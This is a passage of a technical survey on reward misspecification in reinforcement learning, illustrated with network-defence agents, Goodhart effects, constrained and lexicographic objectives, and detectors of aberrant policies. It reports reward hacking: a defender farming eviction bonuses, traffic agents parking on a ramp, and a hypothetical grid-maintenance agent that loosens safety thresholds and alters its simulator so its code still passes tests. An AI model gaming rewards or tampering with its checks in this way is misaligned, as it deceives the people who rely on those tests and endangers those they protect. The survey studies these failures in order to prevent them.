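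| Defender | Penalties | Bonuses | Return | Turns under red's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the route before red arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes red once, then closes the route | −1 | +5 | +4 | 1 |
| Keeps removing red and leaves the route open | −50 | +250 | +200 | 50 |

The best defence gets the lowest score, and the highest score goes to a defender that lets red hold the server half the time.

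This cycle gives blue a net gain whenever the bonus exceeds the penalties that build up before each removal. If red disrupted the server as soon as it arrived, CAGE 2's total penalty for that turn would be 11, so blue would lose 6 points per cycle and would do better to keep red out. A designer who tested the agent only against a disruptive attacker would miss the problem, which would appear with the first attacker that entered the server without disrupting it.

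Making the bonus small does not prevent this either, because the agent can collect it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple environment in which an agent can either stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final goal worth a large reward *M*. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. If the proxy gives just *M*/20 per step for being at the intermediate goal, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying there forever.

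Potential-based shaping fixes the problem with the eviction bonus. Suppose the potential Φ is 5 when the server is clean and 0 when red controls it, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The shaping reward is then −5 for losing the server, 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 for recovering it, and −0.05 for each turn it stays clean. Starting from a clean server, a defender that loses it on one turn and recovers it on the next gets −5 + 0.99 × 4.95 = −0.0995 from shaping. A defender that keeps it clean for both turns gets −0.05 − 0.99 × 0.05, which is also −0.0995. Their total rewards therefore differ only by the original penalty of 1 for red's control, which favours the defender that kept red out.

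Fixed-length episodes also need a potential of zero at the end. Otherwise, after 30 turns at a γ of 0.99, the final term gives 3.7 points to a defender that ends with a clean server, however it spent the earlier turns. Klassen notes the same requirement for tasks without discounting.

Yawning Titan's reward for patching is the closest of the published network-defence rewards to a potential-based reward, because it depends on a change of state. The similarity holds only if the blue agent is also penalised when the vulnerability rises again. If some event raised the vulnerability without a penalty, the agent could collect the reward repeatedly for the same patch.

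Shaping of this kind leaves the ranking of all policies from a given starting state unchanged, so the shaped and original rewards are equivalent by Skalse and colleagues' definition. For the same reason, it cannot correct a mistake in the original reward, such as too low a weight on the server. Parr (2024) adds in the lecture slides *Shaping* that using a potential has the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates of how good each state is. A good potential speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but neither changes what the agent should eventually learn.

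### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

A reward can also fail because it leaves out something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but every attribute uses up a shared resource, and none can fall below its minimum.

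Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the reward includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

In network defence the obvious candidates are security, which the reward mentions, and service to users, which it may not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommendation system whose attributes must satisfy a limit on the sum of their squares. Borrowing that limit, let security *x* and service *y* both be at least 0, with *x*² + *y*² at most 100, and let the owner value their sum. An agent that maximises security alone, starting from a lightly defended network, passes through these states:

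| Security | Service | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 9.9 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The owner gains at first, because giving up a little service adds a lot of security. By the end, adding the last 0.1 of security reduces service by 1.4, and the owner is worse off than with no agent. An owner who checked the agent early on would have seen only improvement.

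The one-point reward that Bates and colleagues used in Yawning Titan omits service in this way and does not penalise restoring a node. If restoring a machine that looks clean makes the network even slightly more likely to be clean at the end of the turn, the best policy is to restore one whenever no other action is more useful, regardless of what its user is working on. Han and colleagues' reward is less prone to this problem because it falls with every node that cannot reach the server.

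Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. One sufficient set of conditions includes diminishing returns, meaning that the more there is of an attribute, the less the person gains from putting more of the resource into it. For a network, service cannot fall below zero, so the loss cannot exceed the harm from a complete outage, which would be greater for a hospital than for a bookshop.

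These results rely on three assumptions that may not hold for a real network. The first is that security and service compete. They don't if blue can patch machines overnight without disrupting anyone, or if a captured server stops working, since protecting it then helps service too. The second is that optimisation runs to completion, whereas practical training often stops far short of the best policy. The third is that the proxy keeps rising with each gain in security. The one-point reward stops rising once the network is clean, so if blue can keep it clean without disturbing anyone, the theorem doesn't imply that service will fall. But the agent isn't rewarded for protecting service either, so the outcome depends on which of several equally rewarded policies training happens to find.

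Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. If the agent has to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, gains in proxy reward are real gains. For a defender, the designer could add a constraint that holds service at its current level while the agent improves security. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the reward to cover the attributes that matter most at that moment. In the table above, that would mean adding service to the reward at about the second row. The revisions have to come faster than the agent can do serious damage, and the agent must not waste resources. If it might waste them, the best guarantee available comes from switching it off immediately.

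### When more optimisation makes things worse

In the table above, the value to the owner rises and then falls while the proxy keeps improving. Researchers call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why it occurs even when no shared resource is involved.

Their explanation also uses visit counts, which for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces and deterministic policies at its corners. Under any reward, the return rises in one fixed direction through this solid. An idealised training run moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along that face and turns again at each new one. If the proxy and true directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the true return rises until the first turn. A turn may take the path more than 90 degrees away from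 the true direction, and from there the true return falls while the proxy return continues to rise.

The three defence policies form a triangle of this kind. If training moves from doing little to guarding the server, then to guarding the other machines, the proxy reward, which weights all machines equally, rises from 2 to 7 to 9. The true value rises from 2 to 16, then falls to 9.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such drops are in small generated environments, including grids, cliffs and random transition tables. In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to make proxies. They increased the optimisation pressure step by step, and the true return dropped after a peak in 19.3% of the experiments.

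That figure is hard to apply to network defence because people do not write rewards by blending random numbers, and their mistakes may be more or less harmful than random ones. The measure also misses some failures. If training had gone straight from doing little to guarding the rest, the true value would have risen from 2 to 9 without falling, so the experiment would have counted as free of the effect even though the defender still lost the server.

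Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping early. The designer supplies an angle θ, the furthest that the true reward could plausibly lie from the proxy. Training stops at the first policy π*ᵢ* for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

Here *J* is the proxy return and ‖*R*‖ is the size of the proxy reward, leaving out any part that cannot affect the ranking of policies. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in the agent's behaviour. Once it falls below the threshold, further training would lower the return under at least one possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer sets θ too low. This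 is a problem when protecting a critical asset, because a designer who badly underestimates the server's weight is also likely to underestimate θ.

Later statistical work treats a candidate policy's proxy score as its true value plus an error, so selecting for higher scores selects for both. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the outcome depends on which of the two has the heavier tail, meaning the greater share of extreme values. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the top-scoring candidates are mostly those with huge errors. Further selection then becomes useless, and with still heavier tails it becomes harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that how the error depends on the true value also matters.

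This is discouraging for protection tasks, where true value reaches its maximum when nothing is lost. A reward made only of penalties also has a maximum, but losses it doesn't count, such as those from the quiet intrusions missing from CAGE 4's penalties, can be as large as the value of the asset.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, when a single setting controls a family of policies, the true reward changes direction at most once as that setting puts more weight on the proxy. A designer who could measure the true reward would then have only one peak to look for. The paper applies this result to methods for choosing among a language model's answers. The geometric account of Karwowski and colleagues offers no such guarantee for a network defender in training.

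The most pessimistic result comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Their lower bound, in bits, is

$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

Here *V*† is the lowest acceptable true value, and *v* is roughly what an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward. The function *d* measures how different two probabilities are, and *p* is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. With *V*† at 0.5 and *v* at 0.01, *d* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, whereas CAGE 2's reward formula fits on one line.

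In their illustration, an agent maintains the software that runs an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The looser thresholds reduce the number of outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

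The theorem fits today's network defenders poorly. It treats the true values of different outcomes as independent, so learning how bad one outage is gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but still not between groups. They also intend the theorem for settings where an agent that knows nothing is harmless. A network under attack is not such a setting, because a defender that does nothing loses the server. A CAGE 2 agent also has no action that lets it rewrite the simulator. The theorem is more relevant to agents with general access to the systems they protect.

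Marklund and colleagues also prove that there is usually some proxy and some limit on optimisation that together do better than an uninformed policy, no matter how little information about the true reward a designer can convey. The theorem does not specify the limit for a reward already in use.

None of these theorems predicts how often practical training will find a harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues state that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their theorem shows that a bad exchange exists somewhere among all possible policies, but a training run visits only a few of them. The algorithm, the starting point and luck determine which ones. Analysing the reward alone could not have distinguished Bates and colleagues' best run on the 50-node network from their worst.

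## Constraints, priority orders and worst-case objectives

An owner may want a defending agent never to lose a particular server. A reward function can't quite express this because it adds everything into one sum. Losing the server becomes a finite penalty in that sum, and the agent accepts the loss whenever preventing it would reduce the total by more than the penalty.

Suppose a reward function deducts 10 points for losing the server and 1 point for restoring a machine, the same amounts that CAGE 2 deducts for a turn of disruption and a restoration. If restoring a machine would cut the chance of losing the server from 8% to 3%, it would save (0.08 − 0.03) × 10 = 0.5 points on average, which is less than the 1-point deduction. The agent therefore gets a higher expected reward by not restoring the machine, and more training will only make it choose this more consistently.

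A larger penalty moves the threshold but doesn't remove it. This restoration breaks even at a penalty of 20 points, but one that cuts the risk by only 0.01 percentage points needs a penalty of 10,000 to break even. An agent with a penalty that large will wipe machines at the slightest suspicion. An infinite penalty gives every policy with any chance of losing the server a score of minus infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer a 1% risk to a 90% risk.

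In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the exact conditions under which a reward can express a set of preferences. One of them, continuity, requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a quiet day, B a quiet day with one restoration, and C the loss of the server. With the penalties above, one restoration is as bad as a 10% chance of losing the server. If an owner would rather restore the machine than accept any chance of losing the server, that preference violates continuity and no reward can express it.

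Hardly anyone would shut down a whole company to lower a risk by one in a billion, so a very large but finite weight could usually express what an owner means by "never". But the owner can't name that weight, and may find it easier to say how much risk is tolerable.

### Limits in place of weights

A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer do this. At each step the agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost *c*. The designer sets a limit *d* on the expected total cost, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

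$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The cost is 1 when the attacker takes the server and 0 otherwise. If the attacker can take it only once per episode and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the probability of losing the server. A limit of 0.05 means the agent may lose it in at most 5% of episodes.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, describe the usual way to train such an agent. It maximises

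$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty weight that training adjusts. After each round, the algorithm measures the cost and updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The constant α sets the size of the adjustments. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

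In the example above, let λ start at 10 and α be 100. At first the agent does not restore, so its risk is 8% and λ rises by 100 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 3 points per round. After four rounds λ reaches 22, which makes restoring worthwhile. The risk drops to 3%, and λ falls by 2 points per round until the agent stops restoring again. From then on λ swings around 20. Over many rounds the agent restores about 60% of the time, which gives an average risk of 5%. The designer did not have to choose the weight of 20, and training against a stronger simulated attacker would have produced a different one.

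Under the limit, the best policy restores at random 60% of the time. No fixed weight makes this policy better than all others. The agent never restores if the weight is below 20 and always restores if it is above 20, and at exactly 20 the 60% policy only ties with the others.

Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate another of their conditions, independence, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. Under the 5% limit, the owner prefers restoring (cost 1 point, risk 3%) to not restoring (cost 0, risk 8%), because only restoring is allowed. Mixing each half and half with a complete lockdown (cost 4 points, risk 0%) gives a cost of 2.5 and a risk of 1.5% for restoring, and a cost of 2 and a risk of 4% for not restoring. Both mixtures are allowed, so the owner now prefers the one with not restoring, which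 has the lower cost. It is hard to see why an owner's preference should reverse like this, which suggests that a hard limit is often a convenient simplification of what the owner wants.

Oddly, this gives the agent no reason to keep the risk below the limit. It will raise the risk from 3% to 5% if doing so saves a fraction of a point.

The designer can also choose which quantity to limit. In network defence, the agent could be rewarded for security and limited to, say, five restorations a day. IT staff can probably judge such a limit more easily than a penalty of 1 point per restoration.

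### How well constrained training works

The swings in the example also occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues explain that the standard update reacts only to the accumulated excess cost, so it responds late and then overshoots. When they trained agents on simulated robot tasks using the standard update and PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, the agents exceeded their cost limits in 68% of training on one task and 81% on another. Adding an estimate of the disturbances that affect the cost, and tightening the limit gradually instead of enforcing it from the start, lowered these figures to 42% and 47%.

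Violations during training harm nobody in a simulator, and the finished policy matters more. When Zhang and colleagues tested finished policies on a simulated swimming robot, the policies still exceeded the limit between 12% and 38% of the time, depending on the method. A designer could therefore be badly wrong to assume that an agent trained with a limit will respect it.

Some limits have to hold in every state, not just on average over an episode. This requires a separate multiplier for each state, which a neural network approximates. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the standard update makes such networks oscillate severely. Its method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and trains the multiplier network towards explicit targets. The resulting agents were safer and earned higher returns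 than agents trained with earlier methods.

The closest test to a protection task comes from power grids. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, developed with grid operators, in which an agent tries to keep a simulated transmission grid running for a month in five-minute steps. One of its two constraints forbids any failure to meet demand and any splitting of the grid into islands, and the other limits the total number of line overloads and the disconnections they cause.

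Marchesini and colleagues trained a constrained version of PPO on the smallest grid, which has 14 substations. An ordinary PPO agent kept this grid running for 74% of the month on average. The constrained agents failed to control it effectively, frequently exceeded their limits, and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained agents did. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task harder to learn. The experiment tested only one algorithm on one grid, so it is weak evidence against constraints in general, but it shows that adding a safety constraint can make an agent less safe.

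Two details of the setup may have made the limits hard to meet. Under the update rule above, a multiplier with a limit of zero can never fall, because the measured cost is never negative. Every accidental blackout therefore raises the multiplier permanently, until the reward hardly matters. The agents also trained with a discount factor of 0.9, so an overload two hours ahead counted only 8% as much as one now, although the limit covered the whole month.

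The cost is also a proxy, with the same weaknesses as a reward. In the grid benchmark, a line that exceeds its capacity by 1% adds as much cost as one that exceeds it by 50%, and all lines count equally. An agent could stay within the cost limit by overloading only the line that supplies a hospital.

Network-defence researchers still commonly add their objectives together into a single reward. Lee, Godin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, list six recent studies of agents that respond to intrusions and mark four as using a two-objective reward. Their own agent's reward is the sum of a security term and a term for keeping operations running. The agent balanced the two well in their tests, but a sum still sets how much operational gain makes up for a given loss of security.

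### The worst cases

A limit on an average can allow rare disasters. Take two defenders and count the hours per episode for which the server is offline:

| Defender | Hours offline | Average | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 in every episode | 3 | 3 |
| Risky | 0 in 98% of episodes, 100 in 2% | 2 | 40 |

A 2.5-hour limit on the average would allow the risky defender and rule out the steady one, although most owners would want the reverse.

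The last column is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a cost *Z* and a tail share *q*, here 0.05, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - \eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The threshold η separates ordinary episodes from bad ones. For the risky defender the best η is 0, which gives a CVaR of 0 + (0.02 × 100)/0.05 = 40 hours. For the steady defender the best η is 3, and no episode exceeds it, so the CVaR is also 3 hours. A designer can minimise CVaR directly or limit it while the agent maximises an ordinary reward. A limit of 10 hours would allow only the steady defender.

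CVaR gives rare losses more weight, but the increase is limited. The 1,000-point loss from the first section happens once in 100,000 episodes and adds 0.01 points to the average. If nothing else goes wrong, it adds 0.2 points to the CVaR of the worst 5% of episodes, which is twenty times as much but still very little. CVaR estimates are also noisier than estimates of the average, because only one episode in twenty contributes to them.

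Optimising for the worst cases can also require memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive a further 0 or 1. If its objective penalises variance heavily enough, the best choice is the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. The agent can't do this unless it remembers the first number. Similarly, a defender that minimises CVaR may need to act differently after 40 hours of downtime than after none, even if the network is in the same state. The designer can solve this by adding the running total of downtime to the agent's observations.

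### Priority orders

To set a limit, the designer has to know what level of safety is achievable. If the limit is too strict, no policy satisfies it, and if it's too loose, the agent takes risks it could have avoided. A lexicographic objective doesn't need a limit. It ranks the goals and uses lower-ranked goals only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. The agent first finds the policies that protect the server best, then chooses the one among them that disrupts users least.

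*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for agents whose goals are ranked by priority. One of them learns a separate estimate of each action's value for each goal. In every state, it discards actions whose estimated value for the first goal is more than a tolerance τ below the best. It then compares the remaining actions on the second goal, and so on down the list.

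Suppose the server survives with probability 97.0% if the agent restores a machine, 96.9% if it places a decoy, and 92% if it waits. If the tolerance is below 0.1 percentage points, the agent restores the machine, no matter how many people are using it. If the tolerance is 0.5 points, restoring the machine and placing a decoy both remain candidates, and the agent places the decoy because that is less disruptive.

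Strict priority leaves lower goals almost no influence because learned estimates hardly ever tie exactly. A tolerance restores their influence, but it also lets the agent give up some safety at every decision, and these losses can add up. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues prove that the long-run loss on the first goal is at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.5 percentage points, the bound is 50 percentage points. Actual losses may be far smaller, but a bound this loose is of little use to the server's owner.

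Experiments by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues show both problems with a strict order. In a grid of safe and unsafe squares, one lexicographic agent was the safest of those tested but never earned a reward for reaching the goal. In a simulation of driving through a busy junction, none of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions better than a random agent, but they still got better at reaching their destination. The researchers call this failing gracefully. For a network defender, it would mean losing the server as often as before while restoring fewer machines, which an owner could easily mistake for progress. The algorithms also aim for a safe final policy but don't guarantee safety during training.

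A compromise is to count each objective only up to a threshold, so that the agent turns to the second objective once the first is good enough. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier such methods had no theoretical guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal state. They propose fixes and a new algorithm, but the designer must still choose a threshold, and the priority order was supposed to avoid the need for such a number.

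### Whether a single number is enough

These methods are part of a wider dispute about reinforcement learning. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They added that a single number can represent many kinds of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences.

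Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations never select some reasonable compromises and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. Suppose there are three ways to run a network, which score 10 for security and 0 for service, 0 for security and 10 for service, or 4 for both. An owner who needs at least 3 for each has to choose the third. But with any weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores only 4 and one of the extremes scores at least 5. Alternating between the extremes would average 5 for each, but on any given day the network would be either useless or undefended.

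Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They proved that if such a reward ranks all policies the same way as a rule for combining several objectives, the rule must be equivalent to a weighted sum. Priority orders and constraints therefore have no equivalent Markov reward, except in trivial cases.

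The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. With finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on the server will make the lexicographically best policy optimal. The weight has to exceed the largest possible difference in the other goals divided by the smallest nonzero difference in risk between two deterministic policies. If the other goals vary by up to 100 points and two policies differ in risk by one in a million, the weight must exceed 100 million. The other goals would then have almost no effect on an agent learning from noisy samples. Skalse and Abate also point out that training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so the ranking of the other policies matters too.

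Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, there are two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. A similar task in network security would be to run different firewalls at a main site and a backup site, so that one flaw can't expose both. If a reward makes it optimal to run firewall A at the main site and B at the backup, and also the reverse, then each firewall is optimal at each site, so running the same firewall at both is optimal too.

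Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete model of a finite environment, so it cannot be used on most networks. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A reward that works on one network may therefore fail on another, even if the owner wants the same thing from both.

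Part of the disagreement is about what a reward may depend on. If it can depend on the whole history, the designer can reward the pair of firewall choices, or give the agent a risk-averse score for the whole episode at the end. Bowling and colleagues show that such rewards can express every preference that satisfies four standard axioms of rational choice, including continuity and independence. Strict priorities and hard limits can violate these axioms, and letting the reward depend on the history does not solve that problem. Silver and colleagues are therefore right about risk-averse utilities if the reward can use the history, and Vamplew and colleagues are right about lexicographic orders. A history-based reward can express CVaR only once the designer has fixed the threshold η.

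### Target values in security games

A designer who uses weights, limits or tolerances needs some basis for setting their values. Researchers faced this problem when protecting physical targets, before they trained network defenders. In a security game, a defender has too few patrols to cover every target, and an attacker observes the patrols before choosing where to strike. Experts assign a value to each target, and a program calculates how often to patrol it. The best-known example is ARMOR, which police at Los Angeles International Airport began using in 2007 to randomise vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols of the terminals.

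Suppose one patrol protects two terminals, worth 10 and 5, and always stops an attack where it is present. If it guards the first terminal with probability *p* and the second otherwise, an attack on the first causes an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*), and an attack on the second causes 5*p*. The attacker chooses the terminal with the larger expected loss, so the defender does best by making the two losses equal. That gives a *p* of two thirds and an expected loss of about 3.3.

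The experts may be wrong about the values, and the attacker may value the targets differently. ARMOR's designers allowed for several types of attacker, assigned each type its own values and a probability, and calculated the best schedule against the mixture. Later researchers let experts give a range for each value and calculated the schedule that does best in the worst case within those ranges. If the second terminal could be worth as much as 9, the schedule above risks a loss of 6 there. Guarding the first terminal about 53% of the time instead lowers the worst loss to about 4.7.

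Errors in the target values do less damage here than in the restoration example. When the value of the second terminal nearly doubles, the patrol's time at the first falls from 67% to 53%, whereas the restoring agent switched completely as its penalty passed 20. The patrol shifts only partly because the attacker in the game responds to the schedule and would exploit a valuable target left unguarded. A network defender that trains against a fixed attack script doesn't have this reason to spread its protection across targets.

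Evidence on how well the deployed systems worked is limited, because nobody can count the attacks that a patrol deterred. Their developers relied mostly on simulated comparisons with other schedules and on the judgement of security staff. The simulations assumed that the experts' values were correct, so they could not test them.

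## Experiments with deliberately misspecified rewards

A simulation that assumes the designer's values are correct cannot show what happens when they are wrong, so some researchers make them wrong on purpose. They write down a true reward, train an agent on a worse proxy, and score the agent on both. This lets them measure how far the proxy and the true reward diverge. The owner of a real network cannot do this without a written true reward.

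### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the founding study of this kind, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in four simulators. In the first, the agent controls a few cars in traffic with simulated human drivers. In the second, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules in a city modelled on Austin, Texas, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the third, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the fourth, it plays the Atari game Riverraid, flying a plane over a river.

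Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these tasks, with three kinds of fault. A network defender's reward could have any of them:

| Fault | Example from traffic | Possible equivalent in network defence | Proxies that led to low true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too small a penalty for losing the server | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of commuting time | Captured machines instead of interrupted work | 3 of 4 |
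| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | Losses counted in only one subnet | 1 of 1 |

Nine proxies are too few to tell which kind of fault is the most dangerous.

The clearest failure comes from a motorway junction where cars join from a side ramp. The true reward increases as commutes get shorter, while the proxy increases with average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. If merging slows 20 cars from 30 to 28 metres per second, parking one car and letting the other 19 drive at 30 raises the average to 28.5, even though the parked car never finishes its commute.

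*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later measured this failure in the same simulator. A policy that imitated human drivers had a true return of −2,280. Training with average speed as the reward lowered the true return to −57,380.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at some size, as the agent switched to a different strategy. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of the drop.

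Making agents more capable in other ways could lower their true reward. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration left its proxy reward about the same but reduced its true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the pandemic agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The same proxy had done no harm when only the size of the network varied, so a reward that passes one such test can still fail another.

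### Detecting an aberrant policy

If true reward can drop without warning, a designer who cannot measure it needs another way to detect the drop. Pan and colleagues tested whether bad policies could be identified by their distance from a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable behaviour. At regular intervals, their detectors measure the distance between the action probabilities of the trusted and the unknown policy in the same state, then take either the mean or the range of these distances over an episode.

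The table shows how often a detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Task | Mean distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Junction, wrong scope | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Junction, wrong measure | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, wrong measure | 59.5% | 88.1% |

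Both distances are Hellinger distances, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. Each detector works well on some tasks but performs close to chance on another, and a designer without the true reward would not know which to trust.

The results look weaker still when the detectors are used to reject policies. Pan and colleagues report each detector's best F1 score, which combines the share of rejected policies that are bad with the share of bad policies that are rejected. On the first task, every detector scores 0.824. Rejecting all ten policies in that task would give the same score, because seven of them are bad.

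Distance from a trusted policy also has a basic limitation, because a policy that defends the server much better than the trusted one will behave differently too.

### Correlation under a base policy

Even plausible proxies can cause these failures. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of their cases, including some where the agent hacked the proxy.

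Laidlaw and colleagues built a definition of reward hacking around this fact. Skalse and colleagues' unhackability condition rules out nearly every useful proxy, so Laidlaw's group started from how people choose proxies. A designer pictures some typical behaviour, represented in the definition by a base policy, and picks a proxy that tracks the goal under that behaviour. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, is *r* > 0. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

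The definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount in states the base policy never visits. Human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp, so when they drive, a high average speed is correlated with short commutes. Optimisation leads the agent to park there, and the correlation no longer holds.

This suggests keeping the agent close to the base policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues worked out how close. Let *J* be the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and let σ be a reward's standard deviation under the base policy *b*. For a true reward *R*, a proxy *R̃* and any policy π that visits only states and actions that *b* also visits,

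$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(b,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved. If μ is the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state and action, then

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_b(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)}$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder. After rescaling both rewards to a variance of 1 under the base policy, the remainder has variance 1 − *r*². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the agent can gain from the remainder by changing where it spends its time. Any gain in proxy reward beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

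The agent should therefore maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

If it can raise this quantity above its value for the base policy, the true reward rises too. Otherwise, perfect optimisation leaves the agent no worse than the base policy.

Developers of language models already penalise departures from a base model, but they usually compare action probabilities. In a long task, that can miss a large change in outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of an agent that doses slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing how often each policy visits each state reveals this change. Their algorithm, ORPO, estimates the difference by training a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions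 from those of the base policy.

The table gives the median true return over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1,290 | −12.29 | −74,800 | 16.94 |
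| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 | Same as above |
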